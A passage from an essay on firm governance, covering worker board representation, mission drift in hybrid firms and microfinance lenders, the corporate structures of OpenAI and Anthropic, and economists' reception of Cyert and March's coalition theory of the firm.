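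Workers have a weaker right in Finland. A 1991 law let employees in firms with at least 150 workers elect 20 percent of either the board or the management group, whichever the employer chose, unless the two sides agreed on something else. According to a VoxEU column by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, workers in about 15 percent of the firms took up the seats, and in 40 percent they negotiated another arrangement, such as regular meetings with top managers. Their paper *Voice at Work* (2025) compared firms above and below the 150-worker line before and after the law. Output per worker rose in the covered firms. Employees were no less likely to quit, but employers dismissed fewer of them during the deep recession of the early 1990s. The effects on wages were positive but small. Since workers got little power to overrule anybody, the researchers think the gains came from better communication.

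In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) followed people in Norway who changed jobs. Those who moved to a firm with worker directors earned more, and their pay was better protected when the firm did badly. But firms with worker directors were also much larger and more unionized, and the advantage disappeared once they took size and union membership into account. They concluded that workers would not gain from a law forcing firms to add worker directors.

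The Norwegian result is a reason for caution about studies that simply compare firms. Scarpino, in *Economic Democracy at Work*, found that German firms with worker directors paid labor a larger share of value added in 2023 and 2024. German law ties the number of worker seats to firm size, so size may explain some of this difference.

The most recent of these reforms, a 2015 French law, extended worker directors to private companies with at least 1,000 employees in France. These companies had to appoint one, or two if the board had 12 or more members. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, compared companies just above and just below 1,000 employees. They measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the reform, because stricter rules on mass dismissals already applied from the same size. This assumes that the effect of the older rules stayed constant. They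 found fewer departures and fixed-term contracts, little or no effect on wages, and no damage to company performance.

### Why the effects are small

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, suggest several reasons why codetermination does so little. The simplest is that shareholders can outvote the workers. On a German supervisory board of nine, the three worker directors need the support of two of the six shareholder directors to win a vote. They may sometimes get it, because a member whose wishes are close to the others' can be useful in a coalition, but shareholder directors are least likely to support higher wages at shareholders' expense. The supervisory board also does not set wages directly.

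Worker directors may also add little where workers have other ways to be heard. German employees can elect works councils, which share decisions on matters such as working hours and dismissal procedures, and unions negotiate pay for whole industries. IZA, a labor economics institute, notes that board seats could duplicate what works councils do or strengthen them. If duplication were the main reason worker directors added little, board seats should matter more where the other institutions are weak. Jäger and colleagues found no larger effect on wages in industries where few workers had a collective agreement, nor where works councils were common.

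Finally, German and Nordic employers and unions are used to cooperating, so they may already settle informally the issues that a board would otherwise vote on. The French study is the best test of this, because relations between French unions and employers are often hostile. The effects in France were about as small as in Germany and Finland.

The shortage of votes is therefore the best supported of these explanations, and the Italian buyouts also support it. Benveniste finds that the gap between high and middling wages shrinks by 7.8 percent after a buyout, against at most 1.4 percent in the codetermination studies, and infers that something important changes when workers hold more than half the votes. This is plausible, since a majority can act without anyone else's agreement. But the buyouts also gave workers the profits, and often followed a crisis that may have changed what people would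 accept. No study here covers firms where workers' share of the votes rises gradually past half while everything else stays the same.

### Would worker directors eat up the firm?

Michael Jensen, whose later argument for a single corporate objective appeared above, and William Meckling made the most influential case against codetermination in *Rights and Production Functions* (1979). They expected workers with power on the board to start "eating it up", meaning they would turn the firm's assets into consumption for themselves. Investors would foresee this and refuse to supply capital. Eventually the country would have less capital, lower wages and more unemployment.

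Workers and shareholders hold different claims on a firm. Suppose a machine costs 100 and brings in 15 a year for ten years. A shareholder who sells her shares after five years still benefits from the later income, because the buyer will pay for it. A worker who retires after five years can't sell his job. If he and his colleagues pay for the machine out of wages, he bears his full part of the 100 but shares in only 75 of the 150, so he would rather have higher wages now. Italian cooperatives come close to this case, because a departing member normally gets back only the capital he put in. Yet Pencavel and his colleagues did not find that cooperatives generally used less capital per worker than other firms in their industries. Cooperatives were more likely to have very little capital per worker, but also more likely to have a great deal.

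The German reform did not bear out the prediction that codetermination would reduce investment. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) summarizes an early version of the study, in which companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital. Jäger and Schoefer now describe the difference more cautiously, as slightly higher use of capital if anything, but nothing suggests that investment fell. Employers also don't seem to think worker directors cost them much, since firms do not cluster just below the size at which the laws begin to apply. Ten major European reforms between 1960 and 2019 had no significant effect on national productivity or output, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

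Jensen and Meckling could answer that this evidence concerns workers who can always be outvoted, while their warning applies to workers with real power. The buyouts come closest to testing that warning, but the estimated 21 percent fall in assets per worker is too uncertain to confirm or refute it.

They also asked why governments have to require codetermination if it benefits both sides, since firms could adopt it voluntarily, as partners in a law firm choose to share control. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear answered in a 1995 analysis of works councils that workers' involvement can enlarge the surplus and still leave owners worse off, because it also gives workers a larger share. If a surplus of 15 rises to 18 but the owners' share drops from 80 to 60 percent, they get 10.8 instead of 12, and they will refuse an arrangement that makes the company as a whole better off. In theory the workers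 could compensate them by accepting lower wages, but they would then have to trust the owners not to take back their say in decisions after wages had fallen. Owners' reluctance therefore does not prove that codetermination is inefficient. The argument explains less about Germany and Finland, where workers' board seats have barely changed how the surplus is divided and owners have had little to lose.

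## Firms with a social and a commercial mission

Workers who own their firm can vote on what they want from it, but some firms exist partly to help people who have no vote and little money, such as poor borrowers or the long-term unemployed, and pay for this by selling things. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, calls them hybrid organizations. They value their social mission at least as much as profit, but rely more on commercial income than on donations. Mission drift occurs when an organization's commercial purpose gradually displaces its social one, or the reverse.

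Any firm in Cyert and March's theory has several goals. A hybrid's goals are harder to reconcile because people think of helping the poor and making money as very different activities. Battilana describes Avante, a Brazilian company that lends small sums to small businesses. When more borrowers defaulted than expected, its managers could raise interest rates, which would hurt the people they meant to help, or keep the rates and accept a lower profit. They kept the rates, and profits recovered over the following months when the company introduced new mobile technology. A lender with less money to spare might have had to choose differently.

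### How a mission drifts

In many hybrids, the people who pay are not the people the mission is for. French work-integration enterprises hire people who have been unemployed for a long time, train them, and sell what they make. The trainees need hours on the production line, which bring in money, and hours with social workers, who help them with health, housing and job applications. A customer whose delivery is late can buy elsewhere next time, but a trainee who loses an hour with a social worker has no similar way to put pressure on the enterprise. Resource dependence theory therefore implies that managers will favor the customer, unless a public funder or another powerful party speaks for the trainees.

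In microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, the borrowers are both the customers and the beneficiaries, but some are more profitable than others. Suppose a lender spends 50 to make and collect a loan of any size, and earns 25 percent of the loan after paying for the money it lends. A loan of 200 just covers the cost, while a loan of 1,000 makes a profit of 200. A lender that needs money has a reason to look for customers who can borrow 1,000, and they are usually less poor.

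Profit is also easier to measure than social benefit. Accountants agree on how to calculate profit, and managers find out quickly when they have missed a target. It is much harder to establish whether a training program changed somebody's life. Battilana cites a Cambodian outsourcing company that tried to correct this by counting the disadvantaged people it hired, the scholarships it provided and the employees who moved on to other jobs. It also appointed a full-time director to watch these figures. At one point the board realized from them that the company had missed its social goals, and gave those goals more attention. However, a company that counts hires may pick the people who are easiest to train.

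Funders can change a mission too. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, three economists who study microfinance, describe the April 2007 public share offering of Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that had begun as a nonprofit. Insiders sold 30 percent of their holdings and made around $450 million. Critics saw the sale as proof that microfinance had become a way to get rich from the poor, but some of the sellers were nonprofit or public investors that could use their gains to help poor people elsewhere. The larger risk may come afterwards, when new shareholders who have paid a high price want profits to justify it.

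An organization changes its coalition whenever it hires. A lender that recruits many bankers gains members who have learned to judge a loan by its return, and some of them will eventually run the organization.

### Two lenders in Bolivia

Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared two Bolivian lenders that dealt with this problem differently. Banco Solidario (BancoSol) grew out of a nonprofit in 1992 and hired experienced people from both banking and social work. The former bankers emphasized repayment and interest, the former social workers emphasized lending to poor entrepreneurs, and their disagreements became personal conflicts.

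Caja Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience, who did not yet think of themselves as bankers or social workers, and trained them as loan officers. It made the same units responsible for social and commercial work, and rewarded employees for the two together. The company kept both goals without the same conflicts.

March's account of coalitions helps explain the difference. Los Andes chose members whose goals it could align, so it had less need to make concessions to win their agreement. But new graduates have less standing to object. If the managers of Los Andes had decided to drop poorer clients, the company would have had few experienced social workers to resist them. Agreement among staff is therefore not enough to show that a mission is safe.

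With only two companies to compare, the effect of hiring is hard to separate from that of other differences between them. BancoSol originally lent to groups whose members guaranteed one another's debts, while Los Andes lent to individuals, so their loan officers did different jobs. Battilana and Dorado conclude that hiring and training can reduce tensions between the social and commercial missions only up to a point.

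Employing specialists doesn't have to lead to conflict that paralyzes a company. In *Harnessing productive tensions in hybrid organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) studied French work-integration enterprises with data from 2003 to 2007. They found that "social imprinting", the founders' early emphasis on the social mission, improved social results directly but also lowered economic productivity, which in turn reduced social results. For example, an enterprise with 40 trainees, half of whom find jobs, places 20. If spending more time on counseling raises the share to 60 percent but lowers sales so that the enterprise can afford only 30 trainees, it places only 18.

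In case studies by Battilana and colleagues, some enterprises did well both socially and commercially by giving the two kinds of work to separate groups that met regularly to settle the trade-offs. The researchers call these meetings "spaces of negotiation". These enterprises divided labor as Cyert and March described, but they also discussed two conflicting goals at the same time, which Cyert and March thought firms usually avoid.

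### Do profitable lenders leave the poor?

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) compared 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries, using one observation per lender from the years 1999 to 2002. It treated small loans and a high share of women borrowers as signs that a lender was reaching poorer people. The table gives averages for three lending methods.

| Method | Lenders | Average loan | Women borrowers | Return on assets | Subsidies as a share of funding |
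|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to individuals | 56 | $1,220 | 46% | +1% | 11% |
| Loans to small groups | 48 | $431 | 75% | −5% | 28% |
| Village banks | 20 | $149 | 88% | −8% | Over a third |

When lenders are grouped by lending method, the group that reached the poorest people lost the most money and relied most on subsidies. But among lenders to individuals, those that covered more of their costs made smaller loans, relative to national income, and lent to more women. Among lenders using the other two methods, covering costs had no clear connection with loan size. However, larger lenders to individuals and to small groups made larger loans and lent to fewer women.

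We can't tell from the study whether any of these lenders drifted, because it contains only one observation of each. A large lender may have started with poor clients and left them as it grew, or it may have grown because it served better-off clients from the start.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, used data from rating agencies to follow 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, usually for about four years each. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though average income per person in developing countries roughly doubled. The share of lending to groups and in rural areas rose, while the lenders reported less of a preference for lending to women. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the industry as a whole had not drifted from its mission. They noted that the average loan size could also have fallen because lenders with smaller loans entered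 the data later.

They also asked what makes a lender's average loan grow. Leaving out deposits and risk, their model starts from the profit on an average client, π = mL − c, where L is the size of the loan, m is the margin the lender earns on each unit lent and c is the cost of serving the client. Rearranging gives

L = (π + c) / m.

If a lender has a margin of 20 percent, a cost of 60 per loan and a profit target of 20 per loan, its loans must average 400. If it raises the profit target to 40, they must average 500. But if it also cuts its cost to 40, it can earn the higher profit with loans that still average 400. A lender can therefore seek more profit while continuing to serve poor borrowers, as long as it becomes more efficient.

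Mersland and Strøm's results fit this. Loans were larger where profit per client or cost per client was higher, and cost mattered more, with an estimate of 0.85 against 0.54 for profit on a common scale. But part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a lender that makes larger loans for any reason will earn more per client. Mersland and Strøm tried to deal with this by using earlier values of profit and cost to predict later ones. That helps less if a lender's loan sizes change slowly, because last year's profit then reflects loans much like this year's.

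### Why average loans are a weak measure

A lender's average loan can rise even if it has not abandoned the poor. Suppose a lender has 100 clients who each borrow 100. Two years later their businesses have grown and they borrow 300 each, and 50 new clients borrow 100 each. The average loan has risen from 100 to 233, although the new clients are as poor as the original ones were and the original ones are now better off. Cull and colleagues do not count this as drift, which they define as a change in the kind of new client a lender accepts or a move toward its wealthier existing clients. Mersland and Strøm do count it, so the two groups could reach different conclusions about the same lender.

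A lender may also take on better-off clients to pay for its work with poor ones. If it has 1,000 clients who borrow 100 each and adds 200 who borrow 1,000 each, its average loan rises to 250. It still serves the original 1,000, perhaps with less need for donations. Cull and colleagues could not tell whether large lenders reached a larger number of very poor people despite their larger average loans.

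Average loan size can also miss drift. If Avante had raised its interest rates, its average loan might not have changed. In the formula, a lender with a higher margin can make smaller loans at the same profit, so one that charges poor people more can appear to be serving them better. And when incomes are rising quickly, a lender whose average loan stays the same may be moving toward relatively richer customers or toward relatively poorer ones.

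Mersland and Strøm suggest better measures, such as the average loan to new customers or the share of clients below a poverty line. Measures should also include the price each group pays. The evidence against industry-wide mission drift is reasonably good on loan size but barely covers interest rates.

### Legal protection for a mission

A benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public benefit as well as to its shareholders. American states began creating this legal form in 2010. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

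Beneficiaries can't enforce this. Only shareholders can sue, and they need to hold 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. Since 2020 a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to give up the status. The law thus adds a goal without adding a powerful member to the coalition to defend it. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, identify the same difficulty for hybrids in general, which have to answer to several groups for two kinds of results.

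A golden share gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company or a change to its charter. It stops a sudden change of purpose, but a lender that slowly stops visiting poor villages does not need the holder's permission. A trust can hold general voting rights and use them to elect directors, so it can also respond to gradual drift. To do so, the trustees need to know what is happening, and much of their information comes from the executives they are supposed to watch.

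There is little good evidence on how much these devices change what companies do. Founders who already care about a mission are the most likely to adopt them, so a comparison with ordinary companies would probably exaggerate their effect. Battilana reports a study of 46 companies that went through or seriously considered certification as a B Corp, a private label that a company must renew by scoring well on its treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. Some companies invested more in their social goals as a result, particularly where the founders were open to changing how they saw themselves. Certification is voluntary and separate from the legal form, so this is at most indirect evidence about the law.

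### OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has changed its structure several times. It announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers spoke of donating $1 billion, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

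In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them held equity in the company and expected to sell some of it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees could withdraw a contribution that the company could not replace. A coalition theorist would have expected the employees to matter, though not necessarily to win so quickly.

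At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Foundation held about 26 percent of the shares at the time, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns. It also agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, in decisions about safety and security.

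The Foundation therefore has far more power than a golden share would give it. But almost all its directors also sat on the company's board when the structure began, and a group that supervises itself is unlikely to notice when it drifts from its mission. The Foundation also became a major shareholder, so a higher share price gives it more to spend on charity. This can conflict with its supervisory role when a safety measure would delay a profitable product.

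### Anthropic

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangement in early October 2026, before the company sold shares to the public. The trust held a single special share and elected four of the seven directors. Common shareholders elected two, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one. One of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats and would not have a majority until the trust filled the fourth. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

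In its October 26 filing to go public, Anthropic kept the trust's power to elect most of the board and added a second protected group, made up of Amodei and six other founders. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), their company, Founder LLC, would own one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, so public investors couldn't outvote the seven even if they all agreed. Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a cofounder.

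Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and can do so without weakening the group's vote. The founders lose control if Founder LLC has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, which avoids one of the OpenAI Foundation's conflicts.

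Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' shares count in such a vote, the other shareholders together hold 49.9 percent and can't reach even a simple majority. The founders could then block investors who wanted to remove the trust, but the trust would also depend on the founders' support. A trustee who wanted to replace the chief executive would have to consider that the chief executive is one of those founders.

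Investors may have influence without votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that several of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares in its public offering, which closed on November 20. Google invested about $10 billion, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, which should make any one funder less important for a while.

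### Drift or renegotiation?

Critics of OpenAI see its history as a drift away from its mission. It promised to work without pressure for financial returns, then accepted investors but capped their returns, and then removed the cap. Each change made the next easier, because it brought in people who would gain from going further. Humanity as a whole, which the mission was meant to serve, took no direct part in the bargaining.

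Cyert and March's theory suggests that such changes are ordinary, since members of any coalition renegotiate when circumstances change. OpenAI could not have built its later models with $130 million. Its defenders can argue that a nonprofit that owns a quarter of a large company and can appoint its directors can do more for its mission than a small laboratory that never took investors' money. The attorneys general, who had legal authority to act for the public, also obtained concessions.

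Decisions in which the mission and profit conflict can help distinguish drift from renegotiation. If managers sometimes give up substantial profit for the mission, the social goal still constrains them. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose is evidence of such a constraint, because it put revenue at risk. The evidence is not conclusive, since the refusal may also have pleased employees and other customers. It is less informative if a trust never overrules the executives, because the trustees may agree with them or be afraid to act.

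An organization that loosened its mission because it needed capital should be willing to restore some of what it gave up once capital is plentiful. If the terms still favor investors even then, this looks like mission drift. The organization can make drift easier to judge by stating in advance which results would count as failing its mission, and by letting someone outside the dominant coalition check the results.

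Microfinance lenders allow a fairly good test. Researchers could record how poor new clients are, and what they pay, before and after a nonprofit lender becomes commercial, then compare the changes with those at similar lenders that stayed nonprofit. The AI companies provide only a few cases, and there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity, so judgments about them will have to rest mostly on what the people in control do when the mission is expensive.

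## How economists and organization theorists received the theory

Many economists doubted that firms could afford to give up profit for other goals for long. If they were right, an economist could safely ignore the bargaining inside a firm. Edward Mason of Harvard expressed a related doubt in 1952, when he commented on Andreas Papandreou's survey of research into how firms decide. In a passage that Simon quoted in his Nobel lecture, Mason confessed "a lack of confidence in the marked superiority" of the newer idea of the firm over the old idea of a single entrepreneur, at least for economic analysis.

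Reviewers were friendlier to Cyert and March's book, as Augier shows. Sidney Winter, who later helped found evolutionary economics, wrote in the *American Economic Review* that it delivered "a major blow" to the theory of the profit-maximizing firm, because it offered a well-developed alternative. The game theorist Martin Shubik called it "a highly promising start". But textbooks kept teaching the profit-maximizing firm, and economists had a well-known argument for keeping it there.

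### Firms that behave "as if" they maximized profit

Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions describe anybody accurately. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, he pointed out, would have to include the color of each trader's eyes. He thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. Economists could therefore say that firms behave as if they maximized profit without claiming that any manager does the calculation. Similarly, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the physics.

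Friedman also expected the assumption to work because firms that come close to maximizing profit, whether by calculation, habit or luck, will prosper and attract capital, while the others will lose money and shrink. The company in the earlier example has revenue of 100 and needs 85 to keep its members. If new competitors push its revenue down to 85, the members have nothing left to bargain over, and a manager who insists on a wasteful showroom may put the company out of business.

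Even so, competition would not remove every goal besides profit. The promise to keep an old plant open cost that company 6 in revenue and saved it 10 in wages, so a company that makes such a promise should outlast one that closes the plant and pays full wages. Competition removes only the commitments that cost more than they save. Friedman could reply that the promise is itself a way of making money, but an economist who did not know about it would wrongly expect the company to buy a machine that could replace the plant.

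Winter criticized the selection argument in 1964. He argued that competition can favor profitable firms only if they keep doing what made them profitable and use their profits to grow. It can also only favor firms that exist, so if nobody has found the best method, the survivors will be the firms using the best method found so far.

Friedman accepted that the assumption of competition works for some questions and fails for others. In *Essays in Positive Economics*, he suggests that treating American cigarette makers as perfect competitors would correctly predict the effect of a higher cigarette tax. The same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when the government held prices down while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but the companies greatly increased it, and Friedman thought each wanted to protect its market share and the prestige of its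 brand. Market share is one of Cyert and March's five goals, though a company may also defend it for the sake of later profits.

### Traffic in the fog

In *Theories of the Firm*, Fritz Machlup (1967), then president of the American Economic Association, applied the argument directly to Cyert and March. He compared the economist's firm to an imaginary driver in a theory of traffic. The theory predicts that fog will slow traffic and increase accidents. It can't predict what any one driver will do, and nobody needs it to. Similarly, price theory can predict how a rise in wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what price a particular company will charge. Machlup joked that a behavioral theory of driving would have to study the family quarrel in the car before Dad decides to pass a truck.

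He then asked whether bargaining among managers would change the prediction. If a government raised the duty on foreign goods that compete with a firm's products, one vice president might want to raise prices and another to produce more. Machlup expected that any compromise between them would probably move the firm in the direction that profit maximization implies. Even if it did not, he thought, the firm's choice would hardly affect an industry with free entry and more than a few firms.

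This argument is strong for industries with many sellers, where Cyert and March had left economists free to use the simpler theory. Machlup conceded that his imaginary firm is much less useful where there are few sellers. Since Cyert and March had started from pricing in such markets, the two sides disagreed less about prices than about whether economists should study firms for their own sake.

Machlup also described a compromise in which economists add two or three of the managers' other goals to profit in a single formula and assume that managers maximize the total. This leaves out the bargaining, because the formula already sets the rate at which managers will trade one goal for another.

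### Simon's reply

Simon's first objection was to the claim that economic theories should be judged only by their predictions about markets. In his Nobel lecture, he said that economists can observe how people make decisions, so a theory that misdescribes those decisions is wrong about something observable. He thought that economists who insisted that businessmen maximize were satisficing in their own choice of theory, accepting one that was good enough instead of looking for the best.

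He also argued that the usual market evidence does not favor maximization. Economists point out that people buy less of a good when its price rises, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that this would happen even if buyers chose irrationally. If shoppers with 100 to spend each pick at random how much to spend on bread, they will spend 50 on average, which buys 50 loaves at a price of 1 and 25 at a price of 2.

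Simon made a similar point about why executives earn more at larger companies. Economists who explained this by profit maximization had to add special assumptions about how talent is distributed among managers. Simon assumed only that, by custom, managers earn a fixed multiple of what their immediate subordinates earn. If every manager has ten subordinates and earns 50 percent more than they do, a company ten times as large has one more layer of management, and its chief executive earns 50 percent more.

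These examples weaken the evidence for profit maximization, but they are not evidence for coalitions. If careless and careful shoppers produce the same demand curve, an economist who cares only about demand can assume either kind. Simon's case is stronger where markets are uncertain or have few sellers. Friedman had defended simplification by noting that the law of falling bodies works well enough even though it ignores air resistance. Simon answered that nobody should use that law to predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses. A firm with organizational slack can respond to a new tax or competitor in several ways, depending on how it makes decisions, so Simon wanted economists to check whether their policy advice would change if they assumed a different decision process.

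### What economists took over

Economists adopted several of Cyert and March's ideas over the next few decades, usually combining them with the assumption that each person is rational. Oliver Williamson did this in a chapter of the 1963 book. In his model, managers like large staffs, comfortable offices and money to invest as they choose, and they can indulge themselves as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. If shareholders will accept 10 and the company could earn 15, the managers have 5 to spend. If bad times reduce the possible profit to 11, they quickly cut staff and expenses. Williamson's model includes organizational slack but not the coalition, because the top managers act as one group with one set of wishes.

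In the 1970s, Williamson returned to conflict inside the firm. Companies sometimes buy a supplier to end disputes with it, but he warned that the disputes may continue afterwards. The supplier's former owner, now a division head, can slant cost reports to get a bigger budget. Williamson called this "subgoal pursuit" and wrote that "distortion-free internal exchange is a fiction". Gibbons thinks Williamson took the idea from March.

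Michael Jensen and William Meckling agreed in 1976 that a firm has no goals. They called it a legal fiction that connects many contracts among individuals, and compared it to the wheat market, which nobody thinks of as a person with intentions. Conflict in their theory arises mainly because people do not bear the full cost of what they do. A founder who owns a whole company won't spend 10 on a grander office that is worth 7 to him. If he sells 40 percent of the shares, the office costs him only 6, so he will. Investors can foresee this and will pay less for the shares, so the founder has a reason to accept auditors and limits on his spending.

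The theory is much easier to use than Cyert and March's because it identifies who loses from a conflict and predicts how they will respond. But it leaves out part of what Cyert and March were trying to explain. If investors can foresee each conflict and settle it through contracts and share prices, nobody has to win support with promises about the company's future products or plants. Those promises matter most when the parties can't write good contracts.

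Masahiko Aoki came closer to treating the firm as a coalition in *The Co-operative Game Theory of the Firm* (1984). He modeled shareholders and employees bargaining over both pay and how fast the company should grow. Employees like growth because it creates promotions. Suppose shareholders and employees have equal bargaining power at a company with a surplus of 15. Without expansion, each side gets 7.5. Expansion would reduce the surplus to 11 but give employees promotions worth 7 to them, for a total of 18, or 9 each. Shareholders would take 9 in cash, and employees would take 2 in cash plus the promotions. Both sides prefer this deal, even though the company grows faster than shareholders would choose if they considered only their own interests.

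Aoki's model predicts how the members will divide the surplus, which Simon had left open. To do this, it assumes that they always reach an efficient agreement, in which neither side could gain more without the other losing. Cyert and March, by contrast, expected members to settle for agreements that left money unused and contained contradictory promises.

In 1988 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied "influence activities", the effort people put into swaying a decision instead of doing their work. Suppose that hearing every department's case would improve a decision by 3, but four department heads would each spend time worth 1 preparing their arguments. The company does better to decide by a fixed rule without hearing them. This may explain why an airline assigns routes to cabin crew by seniority. The rule sometimes puts the wrong person on a flight, but no one gains by lobbying the scheduler.

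Michael Powell combined this idea with Williamson's in 2015. When two companies merge, one head office gets control that two used to have, so people have more reason to lobby it. The head office then needs more rules about who may approach it and what it will consider. Earlier economists had treated bureaucracy as an unavoidable drawback of bringing work inside a firm. In Powell's model, the company chooses bureaucracy to protect its decisions from lobbying. Finding more bureaucracy in merged companies therefore doesn't show that they would do better with less.

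### Information without coalitions

Gibbons concludes that economists have made great progress on March's account of information as a weapon, often without knowing March had suggested it. He thinks economists remain "distinctly behind on the issue of coalitions". They can model a division head who exaggerates, but have much less to say about how a chief executive gathers enough support to close the division.

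One reason may be that a model of slanted reports needs only two people, whereas a coalition that leaves somebody out needs at least three. The excluded person can then keep upsetting agreements, as in the earlier example of the three-person committee. Another reason, according to Gibbons, is that most economic models don't contain orders. The boss chooses something and it happens, so the boss doesn't need to win anyone over. Barnard wrote in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that people won't obey.

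Gibbons sees signs of change in models where employees dissent, managers struggle for control, or working relationships are hard to build and alter. But he admits that economists have yet to capture "even the rudiments" of Cyert and March's view of management.

### The missing pillar

Organization theorists took up the book more eagerly than economists did, and management journals cite it far more often than economics journals do. But organization theorists concentrated on learning and search. *Neo-Carnegie* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Ocasio, 2007) argues that researchers who rely on the Carnegie School gradually lost interest in how organizations make decisions. According to Levinthal and Pham, the paper names four pillars of the school: bounded rationality, specialized decision-making structures, routines and learning, and conflict of interest. Bounded rationality and routines and learning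 got plenty of attention, and specialized structures have recently had more than before. Gavetti and colleagues regard power and politics as the school's missing pillar, though Levinthal and Pham point out that many important studies have dealt with them.

Data availability probably explains much of this. A researcher can calculate an aspiration level for every listed company from its published accounts, then see what each company does after missing it. To observe a coalition, the researcher has to gain access to a company and persuade people to discuss things they may prefer to hide. Simon complained in 1978 that field studies of decisions were extremely costly and that researchers had trouble getting access.

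In *Content and process*, Gaba and Joseph note that studies of aspiration levels usually attribute companies' responses to hidden conflict but seldom observe it. Most also assume that a company's order of priorities is stable and uncontested. This treats the company as something like the single rational person whom Cyert and March had rejected, though one who learns slowly and has several goals.

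Researchers also studied disagreements that did not come from rival interests. In Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, Simon saw two officials who ran the city's playgrounds together argue constantly over money, though they seemed to share objectives and did not appear to be competing for power. One thought of a playground as a green space to maintain and the other as a place where children needed adult guidance. By the 1990s, psychologists had also turned largely to studying conflict in groups whose members share goals. Bargaining over goals cannot explain such disputes, and theorists of learning and perception could study them without it.

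The neglect affected how people understood slack. Williamson, Jensen and Meckling treated it as waste, whereas Cyert and March thought it reduced conflict. Pitelis (2007), in *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm*, connects slack to Edith Penrose's 1959 theory that firms grow because their managers look for uses for spare resources. Gaba and Joseph say that researchers still don't understand when slack goes to innovation and when it goes to reducing conflict. This may depend on how sharply the coalition's members compete over it.

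### What researchers call a coalition

Research on coalitions also suffered because people used the word for different things. Cyert and March meant the whole firm, while Thompson's "dominant coalition" meant the people who set its goals. Others use the word for a few colleagues who get together to push a proposal through.

Stevenson, Pearce and Porter (1985), in *The Concept of "Coalition" in Organization Theory and Research*, tried to settle what "coalition" means. They defined it as a group whose members deliberately organize around an issue, outside the formal structure, know who belongs, and act together to get something from people outside the group. This definition excludes both the firm as a whole and its departments. It would probably also exclude the vice presidents at First, the computer company that failed to agree on a name, because they kept the same allies whatever the issue.

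A narrower definition makes coalitions easier to count, but it changes which claims researchers can test. The claim that companies with more coalitions perform worse makes sense only if a company can contain several coalitions, such as groups of plotters. Cyert and March treat each company as a single coalition, so evidence for that claim would not count against their theory. *The implications of coalition forms for work role innovation* (2014) uses a narrow definition and distinguishes lobbies, cartels, circles and alliances by what their members intend and how alike the members are. In 2021 Murad Mithani and Jonathan O'Brien were still asking, in the title of a review, what exactly a coalition within an organization is.

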